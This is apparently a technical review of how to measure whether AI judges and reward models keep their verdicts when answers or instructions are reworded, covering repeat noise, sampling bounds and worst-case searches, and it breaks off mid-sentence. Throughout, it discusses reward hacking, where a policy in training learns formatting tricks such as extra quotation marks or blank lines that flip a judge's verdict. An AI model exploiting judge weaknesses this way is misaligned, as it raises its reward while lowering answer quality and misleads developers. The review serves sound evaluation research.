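# Average-case and worst-case invariance of AI judges

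## AI judges, rewording tests and the question at issue

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. It reads a question, an answer and usually some statement of what a good answer contains, then returns a verdict. According to *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), AI judges now score benchmarks, filter training data, inform decisions about which models to deploy, and supply the reward in post-training, when developers adjust a language model towards the behaviour they want after its initial training. When a judge supplies the reward, its mistakes can pass into the model being trained.

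An easy way to check an AI judge is to reword an answer without changing its meaning and see whether the verdict stays the same. This check can measure average-case invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same under rewordings drawn at random, or worst-case invariance, the share that no rewording in a given set can change. A judge can do well on average and badly in the worst case, which raises the question of how useful a high average-case score is once a model trains against the judge.

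### What a judge does

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), sorts judges by how many answers they read at once. A pointwise judge grades one answer on its own, say from 1 to 5. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, and a listwise judge ranks a whole set. These modes do not always agree. An answer that scores 5 on its own can lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4. A pairwise judge that prefers A to B and B to C may also prefer C to A. An accept-or-reject judge is a pointwise judge with only two grades. It often has a reference answer to compare with, though many judges work without one.

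A reward model does the same job without writing anything. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a number. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, describe two common ways to train one. The first fits the number to known scores. The second uses pairs in which one response, $y_w$, won and the other, $y_l$, lost, and maximizes

$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

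where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so that training pushes the winner's score above the loser's. A reward model counts as a judge too, since what matters for training is the verdict and not the prose around it.

In mathematics, a program can often compare the final answer with the known one, and reinforcement learning on such checks has produced strong reasoning models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that in many other domains nobody can check the quality of an output directly. No rule settles whether a piece of medical advice is good, for example, but an AI judge can assess it, though fallibly. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), which studies rewards built from written grading criteria, changing the judge alters the trained model even when the criteria stay fixed.

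### How a verdict becomes a reward

A score or an "accept" needs little conversion, since a program can read it as a number. With a rubric, a list of separate criteria, there is one more step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, put each criterion $c_k$ to the judge, get a true or false verdict $z_k$ and combine the verdicts by weight:

$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}.$$

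Here $o$ is the response, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With three criteria of weight 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and the last scores 0.7.

The simplest use of the judge's score is best-of-n selection. A model generates $n$ candidate answers to one prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, $y^* = \arg\max_y r(x,y)$ in the notation of *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The model's weights do not change. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 4, 8, 20 and 40 candidates on medical and scientific questions and had a separate, larger model grade the selected answers. The gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at $n=4$ to 17.2 points at $n=40$. The average candidate stayed about as good, so the whole improvement came from the judge's selection.

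Reinforcement learning does change the weights. Its name for the model under training is the policy. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization trained a second model, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm could tell a good result from a merely normal one. GRPO drops the critic and gets its baseline from the policy's other answers. For each prompt the policy samples a group of answers and the judge scores them. If the rewards in the group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, an answer with reward $r$ gets the advantage

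$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}.$$

The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, and the cycle repeats with new samples from the updated policy. *GRRM* (2026), on reward models for machine translation, points out that an answer becomes more probable only if it scores above the average of its own group, so a judge that ranks two answers in the wrong order pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

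Some numbers help here. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, ran GRPO in about its plainest form, with an accept-or-reject judge as the only reward, 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. When the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A single accepted answer therefore gets about 2.47. If the judge accepts four of the eight, each gets 0.94, and if it accepts seven, each gets 0.35. An accepted answer thus gets seven times as much when the rest of the group fails as when nearly all of it passes. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every answer's score equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. Zhang and colleagues consider such uniform groups a drawback of coarse verdicts. When they replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties within groups became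 less frequent in all eight of their settings.

As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes it, GRPO makes the model more like the answers marked as correct and less like the rest. Lyu and colleagues left out GRPO's standard penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from a reference model's. The advantage formula uses only the marks, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets exactly the advantage that a right answer would have got in its place.

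### Testing a judge without correct labels

The obvious way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with correct ones. People have to produce the correct verdicts, which is slow and expensive, and competent people may disagree about open-ended answers. The verdicts must also cover the responses the judge grades in training, which are new in every run. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, a single run produced 76,800 responses, even with a small policy and only 300 training steps. They could check these by rule because the problems had integer solutions. Labelling that many pieces of medical advice by hand for every run would be impractical.

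Developers validate a judge on a small sample and hope the results carry over. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source test suite from the RAND Corporation, that agreement with human raters on a small set gives limited assurance about how a judge will respond to ordinary variation in format, wording or length.

Software engineers met the same difficulty long before language models and called it the oracle problem. A test needs an oracle, some way to tell whether an output is right, and often there isn't one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way round this. For example, a program might find the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way links that is too large to check by hand. If the program reports a distance of 34 from $a$ to $c$, it must also report 34 from $c$ to $a$. If a second run gives a different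 distance, the program has a bug, even though nobody knows the true distance.

The relation that must hold between the two outputs is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of the method by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), breaks a test into four steps, which apply unchanged to a judge. The tester picks a source input, here an answer for the judge to grade, and transforms it into a follow-up input, here the same answer in other words. The judge grades both, and the tester checks whether the relation holds. In the simplest case, the relation is that the two verdicts are equal. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a relation is a necessary condition of correctness. It is not a sufficient one, because the shortest-path program would pass the test above if it returned 40 in both directions, even if the correct answer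 were different.

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that a single relation can serve for millions of tests without labels. In the underlying study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), his group ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations from the literature on language processing. The models broke the relation in 18% of tests on average. One relation is that paraphrasing the input should not change the result. In the study's example, a model answered "neutral" for the original input and "entailment" for the paraphrase. But such relations don't always hold for language, and when Terragni's group read through 937 of the violations, only about 62% were real faults.

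### Rewrites and flips

A rewrite is a changed version of a judge's input that is meant to keep everything relevant to the grading criterion. A flip is a change of verdict between an input and its rewrite. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the question is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", and the answer is "Dolphin and shark." Suppose the judge's whole instruction is to accept an answer that names two ocean animals and to reject any other. The changes to the answer below follow the patterns in *reWordBench*, but the change to the instruction is invented.

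| What changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, by paraphrase | Dolphin and shark. | Shark and dolphin. |
| Answer, by spacing | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin and shark . |
| Answer, by typing error | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin anw shark. |
| Judge's instruction | Accept the answer if it names two ocean animals; otherwise reject it. | Reject the answer unless it names two ocean animals. |

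Changes to the answer are response-side rewrites, and changes to the judge's instructions or rubric are judge-side rewrites. The difference is one of control. A policy writes the answer, so it can come to write "Shark and dolphin." if that pays better. It has no hand in the wording of the instruction. Judges do react to that wording, though. The title of *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses "policy" for the written safety rules that a judge applies, not for a model under training, and one of its tests only moved the exceptions in those rules to the front, with the content unchanged. This flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the baseline. (Wu and colleagues also reword the question itself, which the policy does not control either.)

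A verdict can flip in either direction. If the judge accepts "Dolphin and shark." but rejects the version with the typing error, a good answer loses its reward. If the judge rightly rejects "Dolphin and camel." but accepts the same words inside ten pairs of quotation marks, that is an upward flip, from rejection to acceptance, and a policy in training would earn reward for the quotation marks. A judge may also grade an identical input differently the second time, so some flips have nothing to do with the rewrite. Dev and colleagues include a test that only repeats inputs, and a fair count of flips has to allow for this repeat noise.

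Whether a change counts as a rewrite depends on the criterion. "dolphin n shark lol" still names two ocean animals, so a judge of correctness should accept it, but a judge of professional tone has good reason to mark it down. Ludwick and Hsiao make this point about formatting, which should be irrelevant to a judge of faithfulness but may matter to a judge of professionalism. They applied the Judge Reliability Harness's fixed library of seven kinds of change to judges of five qualities, and 25 of the 35 combinations fitted what the judge was supposed to measure. Wu and colleagues deal with a milder form of the problem by comparing rankings. Quotation marks around an answer might deserve a slightly lower score for style, so Wu and colleagues add them to both the better and the worse response and check that the better one still ranks higher.

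### From a high invariance rate to a safe reward

Suppose that a judge has been through such a test and kept its verdict on, say, 95% of randomly sampled rewrites. It is tempting to conclude that a policy can safely train against it. Wu and colleagues supply part of the motivation. A policy in training exploits whatever accidental cues a reward model has picked up, they argue, and the result can be reward hacking, where the reward goes up while the quality goes down. They also trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, and the outputs chosen or trained with its help won up to 59% of comparisons against those from a standard one. They do not claim that a high invariance rate makes a judge safe. To get from the rate to that conclusion takes four further premises:

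1. The sampled rewrites resemble what the judge will meet in training. A test gets its rewrites from somewhere, perhaps a paraphrasing model or a program that inserts typing errors. In training, the answers come from the policy. The measured rate carries over if both sources vary their answers in much the same way.
2. Flips that are rare in sampling stay rare during optimization. If 5 in 100 rewrites change the verdict before training, then roughly 5 in 100 of the policy's own variations should still do so at the last step.
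3. The remaining flips act like random noise. They strike without regard to any property of the answer that the policy could learn to produce, so over many groups they cancel out. They may slow learning down, but they do not steer it.
4. A verdict that survives rewording tracks quality. An invariance rate compares the judge with itself, whereas a reward has to agree with the merit of the answer, and this premise connects the two.

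If all four premises hold, a judge with a high invariance rate is a safe training reward, meaning that a policy that earns more reward from it also gives better answers. Premises 1 to 3 are meant to establish that the flips are harmless. Premise 4 has to justify trusting the verdicts that do not flip, which are 95 in every 100 for this judge.

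## Invariance measured on randomly sampled rewrites

The 95% in that example is an estimate of the judge's average-case invariance rate. Let $x$ be an item, meaning everything the judge reads: its instructions, the question and the answer. Let $J(x)$ be the verdict, and let $t$ be a rewrite that turns $x$ into $t(x)$. The tester's source of rewrites defines a probability distribution $D$ over them. The average-case invariance rate is

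$$I(J,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t\sim D}\Big[\Pr\big(J(t(x)) = J(x)\big)\Big].$$

The expectation averages over items and rewrites. The probability inside it accounts for a judge that can give different verdicts on the same input. To estimate $I$, the tester samples many item-rewrite pairs and finds the fraction for which the verdict stays the same. The flip rate is $1-I$.

The invariance rate depends on the distribution of rewrites $D$ as much as on the judge $J$. Suppose a judge never reacts to a paraphrase but changes half its verdicts when the answer contains a typing error. If one rewrite in ten is a typing error and the rest are paraphrases, the rate is 95%. The same judge would score 100% on paraphrases alone and 50% on typing errors alone. An invariance rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports $D$.

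### Subtracting repeat noise

Even at temperature zero, where a language model should always choose its most probable next word, judges accessed through a provider's API can give different verdicts on identical inputs. If a judge accepts an input with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 when the verdict never changes and 50% when $p = 0.5$. The repeat noise is the average of this probability over all items. Subtracting it from the flip rate gives the excess flip rate, the part the rewrite may have caused.

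*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* applies this correction to judges that read a record of what an AI agent did and call it safe or unsafe. The paper appeared in May 2026 and tested four small, cheap judges; a revised version adds a more powerful one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers took 500 records from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge, and wrote one set of safety rules with six prohibitions. For each record, another language model reworded the rules in several ways, three of which should preserve the meaning: changing the syntax, substituting synonyms, and moving the exceptions to the front. For example, substituting synonyms turned "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization" into "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent."

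Three people compared each rewording with the original on six points, such as scope, exceptions and the default verdict in doubtful cases. A rewording entered the test only if all three found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers had the rest regenerated until they passed too. A lawyer might still object to replacing "authorization" with "consent".

The judge evaluated each record three times with the original rules. The noise for a record is the share of the three pairs of verdicts that disagree. If the verdicts are safe, safe and unsafe, two of the three pairs disagree. The majority verdict, here "safe", counts as the verdict on the original. The table gives the results in percent.

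| Judge | Records | Excess, syntax | Excess, synonyms | Excess, exceptions first | Excess, pooled | Repeat noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 245 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 6.3 |

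Rewording accounts for most of Gemini-3-Flash's flips but has no clear effect on GPT-5.4-mini. Adding the noise back gives similar raw flip rates, about 8.7% for Gemini-3-Flash and 7.9% for GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4-mini changes its verdict almost as often when the wording stays the same, while Gemini-3-Flash rarely does. Correcting for this noise leaves GPT-5.4-mini with a flip rate of 1.1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

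The figure for Gemini-3-Flash also leaves out many unreadable verdicts. The judge had to return its verdict in a fixed format, and for 55 of its 300 records the researchers could not read enough verdicts to measure the noise. For the other 245, they could not read 153 of the 735 verdicts on reworded rules. If each of those 153 counts as a flip, the excess rises from 7.6% to 26.6%. A training program has to give some reward even when it cannot read a verdict, so it cannot drop these cases as a tester can.

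A judge that ignored the rules would also show high invariance. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the strict rules with lenient ones. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the verdicts do depend on the rules.

### What a negative excess means

GPT-5.6 Sol has an excess of −0.8%, meaning that it changed its verdict slightly less often after a rewording than between identical runs. With 200 records, chance alone could easily produce a gap this small.

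The method also tends to give negative values for a noisy judge, because a majority of three runs varies less than a single run. If the judge calls a record unsafe in one run out of ten, two single runs disagree on it 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with the majority of three others only about 12% of the time. A rewording with no effect would therefore show an excess of about −6 percentage points on such records. The paper's proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that both comparisons are between single runs.

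A negative excess can also hide a real effect. Suppose the judge calls a record unsafe with probability $p$ under the original rules and $q$ under the reworded ones. For single runs, the expected excess is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p).$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ this comes to −8%. The rewording has changed the judge's verdict probabilities a lot, but towards the verdict it already favoured, so its verdicts agree more often than before. The −0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol is best read as finding no extra flips with these rules. It does not show that wording has no influence on this judge.

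The researchers still label GPT-5.6 Sol "fragile" because 31% of its flips occurred on clear-cut records after rewordings that kept the meaning. But they did not correct this share for repeat noise. A judge that flips just as often on identical inputs will produce many such flips regardless of the rules, so the evidence for the label is weak.

### How far the rate moves with the distribution

The table shows how the excess depends on $D$. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it is 0.6% for synonyms and 9.1% for exceptions at the front. The pooled figure of 3.5% weights the three kinds of rewording roughly equally, and a tester who chose different weights could have reported anything between 0.6% and 9.1%.

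The ranking of the judges is no more stable. When the researchers repeated the test with a second set of rules, built from ASSEBench's own list of risks, GPT-5.4-mini's excess rose from 1.1% to 6.1%, moving it from the lowest of the four small judges to the highest. Claude Haiku 4.5's excess fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. The excess also depends on which records are used. With the first set of rules, GPT-5.4-mini had an excess of 3.2% on records from ASSEBench and −2.9% on records from R-Judge.

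Results can also depend on the date of the test. When the researchers later collected new verdicts with the first set of rules, Gemini-3-Flash's excess had fallen from 7.6% to 3.2% and its repeat noise had risen from 1.1% to 4.8%, while its raw flip rate had barely changed, from about 8.7% to 8.0%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* says changes by the provider may be the cause and recommends recording the judge's version and the test date with every result. A developer who trains for weeks against a judge on someone else's servers also faces the risk that the judge's behavior will change during that time.

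### Rewording the question put to the judge

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reworded a much shorter text, the line that tells a judge what to decide. The current version of their benchmark has 880 items with human labels and results for 25 judges. In an earlier version, since withdrawn, one wording reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", so judges that had answered correctly appeared to change their decisions.

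Every item belongs to one of four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, or choosing the better of two responses. Each task has five wordings, and each item uses two of them. One pair for the true-or-false task is "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." The judge receives each wording twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues compute how often its verdicts agree across the two wordings, subtract how often they agree when the wording stays the same, and average the result over judges.

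| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Agreement lost to rewording, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 |
| Factual accuracy | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 4.5 |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss below 2 points as unimportant in practice. All four average losses are above 2 points, but seven of the 25 judges come from one company, and models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. Once the analysis accounts for this, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy are clearly above 2 points.

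The large loss on coherence comes mostly from the five-grade scale, which allows more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the grades into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell to 7.4 points. This smaller loss does not mean that accept-or-reject judges are more trustworthy, because a judge's confidence in an answer can drop sharply while it still accepts the answer, and the test counts that as perfect stability.

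A judge only counts towards these averages if it agrees with itself on at least 90% of repeats for the task in question. The reason is that subtracting the noise makes a noisy judge look better than it is. For one item, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities of verdict $k$ under the two wordings. Agreement across wordings has probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$, and agreement with itself has probability $\frac12\sum_k (p_k^2 + q_k^2)$ on average. The difference is

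$$-\tfrac12 \sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2,$$

which for an accept-or-reject judge is simply $-(p-q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two probabilities of acceptance. If a rewrite turns certain rejection into certain acceptance, the loss on that item is 100 points. If it raises the probability of acceptance from 50% to 70%, the loss is only 4 points. Yet a policy that earned 1 for each acceptance would gain 0.2 per answer from a rewrite of that second sort, which is a considerable incentive.

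Bellibatlu and colleagues observed this effect when they had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge coherence. When they queried it directly, its verdicts matched 99.8% of the time on repeated runs and 79.2% of the time across wordings, a loss of 20.6 points. They then sent the same items in batches of fifty through an agent program that gave them no control over the temperature. Agreement fell to 68.4% on repeated runs and 56.0% across wordings, so the measured loss shrank to 12.4 points even though the verdicts had become less dependable. A small excess is therefore reassuring only if the repeat noise is also small. GPT-5.6 Sol's excess of −0.8% is less reassuring than it looks because its repeat noise is 6.3%.

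The safety-judge stress test and JudgeSense both use judge-side rewrites. A developer normally chooses one wording before training and keeps it. The flips in these studies show that some verdicts depend on an arbitrary choice of words, which is a good reason to distrust those verdicts. But a policy cannot cause these flips through its answers, so the flip rates do not measure how the judge will react to variations in those answers.

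### Rewording the answers

For their experiments with the Judge Reliability Harness, Dev and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each answer and write longer and shorter versions with the same content. Three further tests changed only the layout, by adding blank lines, spaces or indentation. Four judges then graded the results on three benchmarks: a set of student essays, graded from 1 to 6, and HarmBench and FORTRESS, which mostly call for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful.

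The scores below are the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the answer | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeat of the identical answer) | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Layout, three tests | 35.0 to 52.5 | 50.0 to 61.7 | 72.5 to 82.5 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| Longer version | 42.5 | 76.7 | 65.0 |
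| Shorter version | 47.5 | not reported | 72.5 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes of layout lower the judges' scores more than changes of wording do, except on FORTRESS. If this is right, it matters for training, since a policy can add a blank line more easily than it can improve an argument. But the evidence is thin. A judge loses points for a wrong verdict even if it gave the same verdict before the change, so these scores are not flip rates. Dev and colleagues also don't subtract the repeat noise. On the essays, the judges scored only 37.5% when nothing had changed, so a score of 35.0% after a change of layout is little evidence that the layout affected them.

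The HarmBench results do fit Dev and colleagues' conclusion. Layout changes lower the score from 68.2% to between 50.0% and 61.7%, while a paraphrase raises it slightly. On FORTRESS, the paraphrase lowers the score and layout changes barely affect it. But Dev and colleagues used only about ten items from each benchmark to save costs, so a single verdict can move a judge's score by as much as ten points. Their design is closer to training conditions than the other two, but the sample is too small to establish a flip rate.

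### How much a sample can establish

Suppose a tester draws 200 independent pairs of item and rewrite and finds no flips at all. If the true flip rate is $f$, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^{200}$, which drops to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

This is the 95% upper bound. A larger flip rate would have produced at least one flip in more than 95% of such tests. For $n$ draws without a flip, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% requires about 3,000 draws without a flip.

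A flip rate of 1.5% would produce more than 1,100 flips among the 76,800 responses in a single small training run by Lyu and colleagues, if the policy's variations were like the rewrites in the test. The uncertainty is wider if the tester does find flips. For example, ten flips in 200 draws give a measured invariance rate of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate is 2.4% to 9.0%.

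An excess flip rate takes more data to estimate than a single rate, because it is the difference between two uncertain rates. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* gives a formula for the required sample size. With repeat noise of 5%, a test needs about 185 records for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 5 points, and 477 for an excess of 3 points. For an excess of 1 point, the formula gives roughly 3,900. The largest sample in the study was 500, so it could well have missed a small excess.

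All of these figures assume independent draws, and testers rarely have them. It is much cheaper to rewrite 20 answers ten times each than to collect 200 answers. But if a judge is unsure about an answer, many rewrites of that answer will flip its verdict, and if it is sure, perhaps none will. With $n$ items, $m$ rewrites of each and a correlation $\rho$ between flips on the same item, the effective number of draws is about

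$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

For 20 answers with ten rewrites each, a correlation of 0.5 between rewrites of the same answer makes the 200 draws equivalent to about 36 independent ones. In the extreme case, where either all rewrites of an answer flip the verdict or none do, the tester has only 20 independent draws. Finding no flips then gives an upper bound of 14% on the flip rate instead of 1.5%.

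The usual remedy is the clustered bootstrap. The analyst repeatedly draws whole items at random from the sample, each with all its rewrites, and measures how much the result varies. Both the stress test and JudgeSense do this. Bellibatlu and colleagues also tried drawing whole search topics, since their 250 relevance items came from only 50 topics. This made almost no difference to their intervals, but they could only know that after computing it. When there are few items, the intervals are wide anyway. On 50 records from R-Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an excess of 4.6%, with an interval from 0 to 13.6%.

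To generalize to new wordings, a study must sample rewrites as well as items. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that their five wordings per task are a fixed set, so their intervals describe the effect of only those wordings. Adding more items would not extend the result to other wordings.

### What a high rate licenses

Suppose a tester has avoided all these problems and found no flips in 200 independent draws. The tester can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the probability of a changed verdict is at most 1.5% when the same judge, with the same settings, is given a new item from the same source and a new rewrite of it drawn from the same $D$.

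The claim is about an average, so it may not hold for any particular item. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 language models. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, yet some models gave conflicting answers to up to 47% of the questions when they were paraphrased. These models were answering questions, not judging, but an average can hide inconsistent judgments in the same way.

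The claim is also limited to $D$. If the rewrites come from another distribution $D'$ and the items stay the same, all that follows in general is

$$|I(J,D) - I(J,D')| \le \mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of rewrites. It lies between 0 and 1. If the distance is 0.3 and the flip rate is 1.5% under $D$, the flip rate under $D'$ could be as high as 31.5%.

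Premise 1 of the argument for a safe reward, that the sampled rewrites resemble what the judge will be given in training, requires a small distance between the tester's $D$ and the variation in the policy's answers. For the safety-judge stress test and JudgeSense the distance is 1, the maximum, because a policy never rewords the judge's instructions. At that distance the bound gives no information. The Judge Reliability Harness does reword answers, but its paraphrases come from GPT-4o mini following fixed instructions, and Dev and colleagues did not compare them with the answers of a policy in training. There is little reason to expect a close match, because a paraphrasing model has to preserve the content of one given answer, whereas a policy writes each answer afresh and may vary its length, layout, tone and reasoning at once. Faghih and colleagues call their carefully filtered paraphrases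 a conservative lower bound on the variation in real questions, and filtered paraphrases of answers probably understate a policy's variation in the same way.

A tester can bring the two distributions closer by sampling many answers to each question from the policy itself, finding pairs that differ only in ways the grading criterion should ignore, and comparing the judge's verdicts on each pair. The resulting rate applies to the policy that wrote the answers, so premise 1 can hold at the start of a run. But each GRPO step makes the answers that the judge just rewarded more probable, so the policy soon draws its variations from a distribution that the tester never sampled.

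## Invariance when a search looks for flips

A tester who cannot foresee which rewrites a policy will produce can set a stricter standard than a good average, namely that no rewrite in some large set $T$ changes the verdict. Worst-case invariance is the share of items that meet this standard:

$$W(J,T) = \Pr_x\big[J(t(x)) = J(x)\ \text{for every } t \in T\big].$$

The average-case rate $I(J,D)$ averages over rewrites, whereas $W$ counts an item as invariant only if every rewrite leaves the verdict unchanged. If one rewrite in a thousand changes the verdict on an item, the item counts as 99.9% invariant in $I$ and as a failure in $W$. When $D$ draws only from $T$, $W$ therefore cannot exceed $I$, but it can be far lower. For a judge with repeat noise, $J(x)$ must be the most frequent verdict, because otherwise noise alone would eventually flip almost every item.

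$W$ depends on $T$ much as $I$ depends on $D$. Adding rewrites to $T$ can lower $W$ but never raise it, and an empty $T$ gives a perfect score, so a worst-case score can't be interpreted without a description of $T$.

The formula comes from work on image classifiers. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the worst-case loss on an input $x$ as

$$\mathbb{I}\big[\exists\,\delta\in\Delta:\ h(x+\delta)\neq y\big],$$

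where $h$ is the classifier, $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes and $y$ is the correct label. This loss compares the classifier with the truth. $W$, like $I$, compares the judge only with itself, so even perfect worst-case invariance leaves premise 4, that a stable verdict tracks quality, without support.

### Three judges with the same average

Let $f(x)$ be the flip rate of item $x$, the probability that a random rewrite from $D$ changes the verdict on $x$. The average-case rate is one minus the mean of $f$ over all items, and very different judges can have the same mean. Each of the three judges below keeps its verdict on 98% of random rewrites.

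- Judge A flips on 2% of the rewrites of every item.
- Judge B flips on 4% of the rewrites of half the items and never on the other half.
- Judge C flips on every rewrite of 2% of the items and never on the rest.

Suppose someone draws $k$ independent rewrites of each item and looks for at least one flip. For an item with flip rate $f$, the probability of finding one is $1-(1-f)^k$. The table shows the expected percentage of items that flip at least once.

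| Random rewrites per item | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 18.3 | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 86.7 | 49.2 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 50 | 2.0 |

If $T$ contains everything $D$ can produce, worst-case invariance is 0% for Judge A, 50% for Judge B and 98% for Judge C. The 98% average only loosely constrains the share of items that flip within a fixed number of draws. Because $1-(1-f)^k$ is concave in $f$, that share is highest for a given mean flip rate when all items have the same rate, and lowest when each item flips either always or never. For any judge with a 98% average, between 2% and 87% of items therefore flip within 100 draws.

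A tester who draws one rewrite per item can't tell the three judges apart, however many items there are, because the probability of a flip on a randomly chosen item is 2% for all three. One rewrite per item is still the best design for estimating the average. To learn how the flips are distributed across items, the tester has to rewrite each item more than once. Two rewrites per item are enough to recognize Judge C, which flips on both for 2% of items, compared with 0.04% for Judge A and 0.08% for Judge B. Telling A from B takes dozens of rewrites per item.

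The evidence on repeat noise suggests that flips concentrate on a minority of items. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same comparisons ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts, the flip rate was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where the verdict ever changed. So only about one comparison in eight can have changed, considerably fewer than if the flips had been spread evenly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates for GPT-4o mini of 28%, 44% and 46% on three coding questions and at most 4% on three knowledge questions.

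Real judges look more like Judge C than Judge A in these figures, which would be good news, but the figures come from identical inputs or neutral comparisons. A judge that always gives the same verdict on an unchanged answer may still give a different one when somebody edits the answer. Ten runs also can't distinguish an item that never flips from one that flips once in a thousand tries, and that difference matters when a search makes thousands of tries.

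### Measures between the average and the worst case

The middle rows of the table report a measure that *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) calls worst-of-$k$. It draws $k$ random changes to an input and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With $k=1$ it gives the ordinary flip rate, and as $k$ grows it approaches the worst case over everything $D$ can produce.

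A search can use the results of earlier attempts to decide what to try next instead of drawing at random from $D$, so the number of random draws no longer describes the effort. The tester should instead report the search budget, which consists of the number of judge calls per item and the access to the judge. With verdicts alone, a search cannot distinguish a near miss from any other failed attempt. With the judge's score or its probability of "accept" as well, it can identify which attempts came closest. With the model's weights, it can calculate which changes would move the verdict. The any-flip rate is the share of items for which a search with a stated budget finds at least one flip. If the search stays inside $T$ and its flips are genuine, the any-flip rate may understate $1-W$ but cannot overstate it.

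Robey and colleagues propose a different compromise, which ignores a small fraction $\rho$ of the changes. Applied to a judge, an item fails only if its flip rate exceeds the tolerance, so the share of failing items is

$$\Pr_x\big[f(x) > \rho\big].$$

The choice of the tolerance $\rho$ matters a great deal for Judge A. Every item fails at 1%, and none fails at 3%. For Judge B, half the items fail at both tolerances, and for Judge C, 2% fail at both.

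Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, replace the fixed tolerance with a sliding scale. They measure the loss $\ell$ on each changed input and combine the losses in a $q$-norm,

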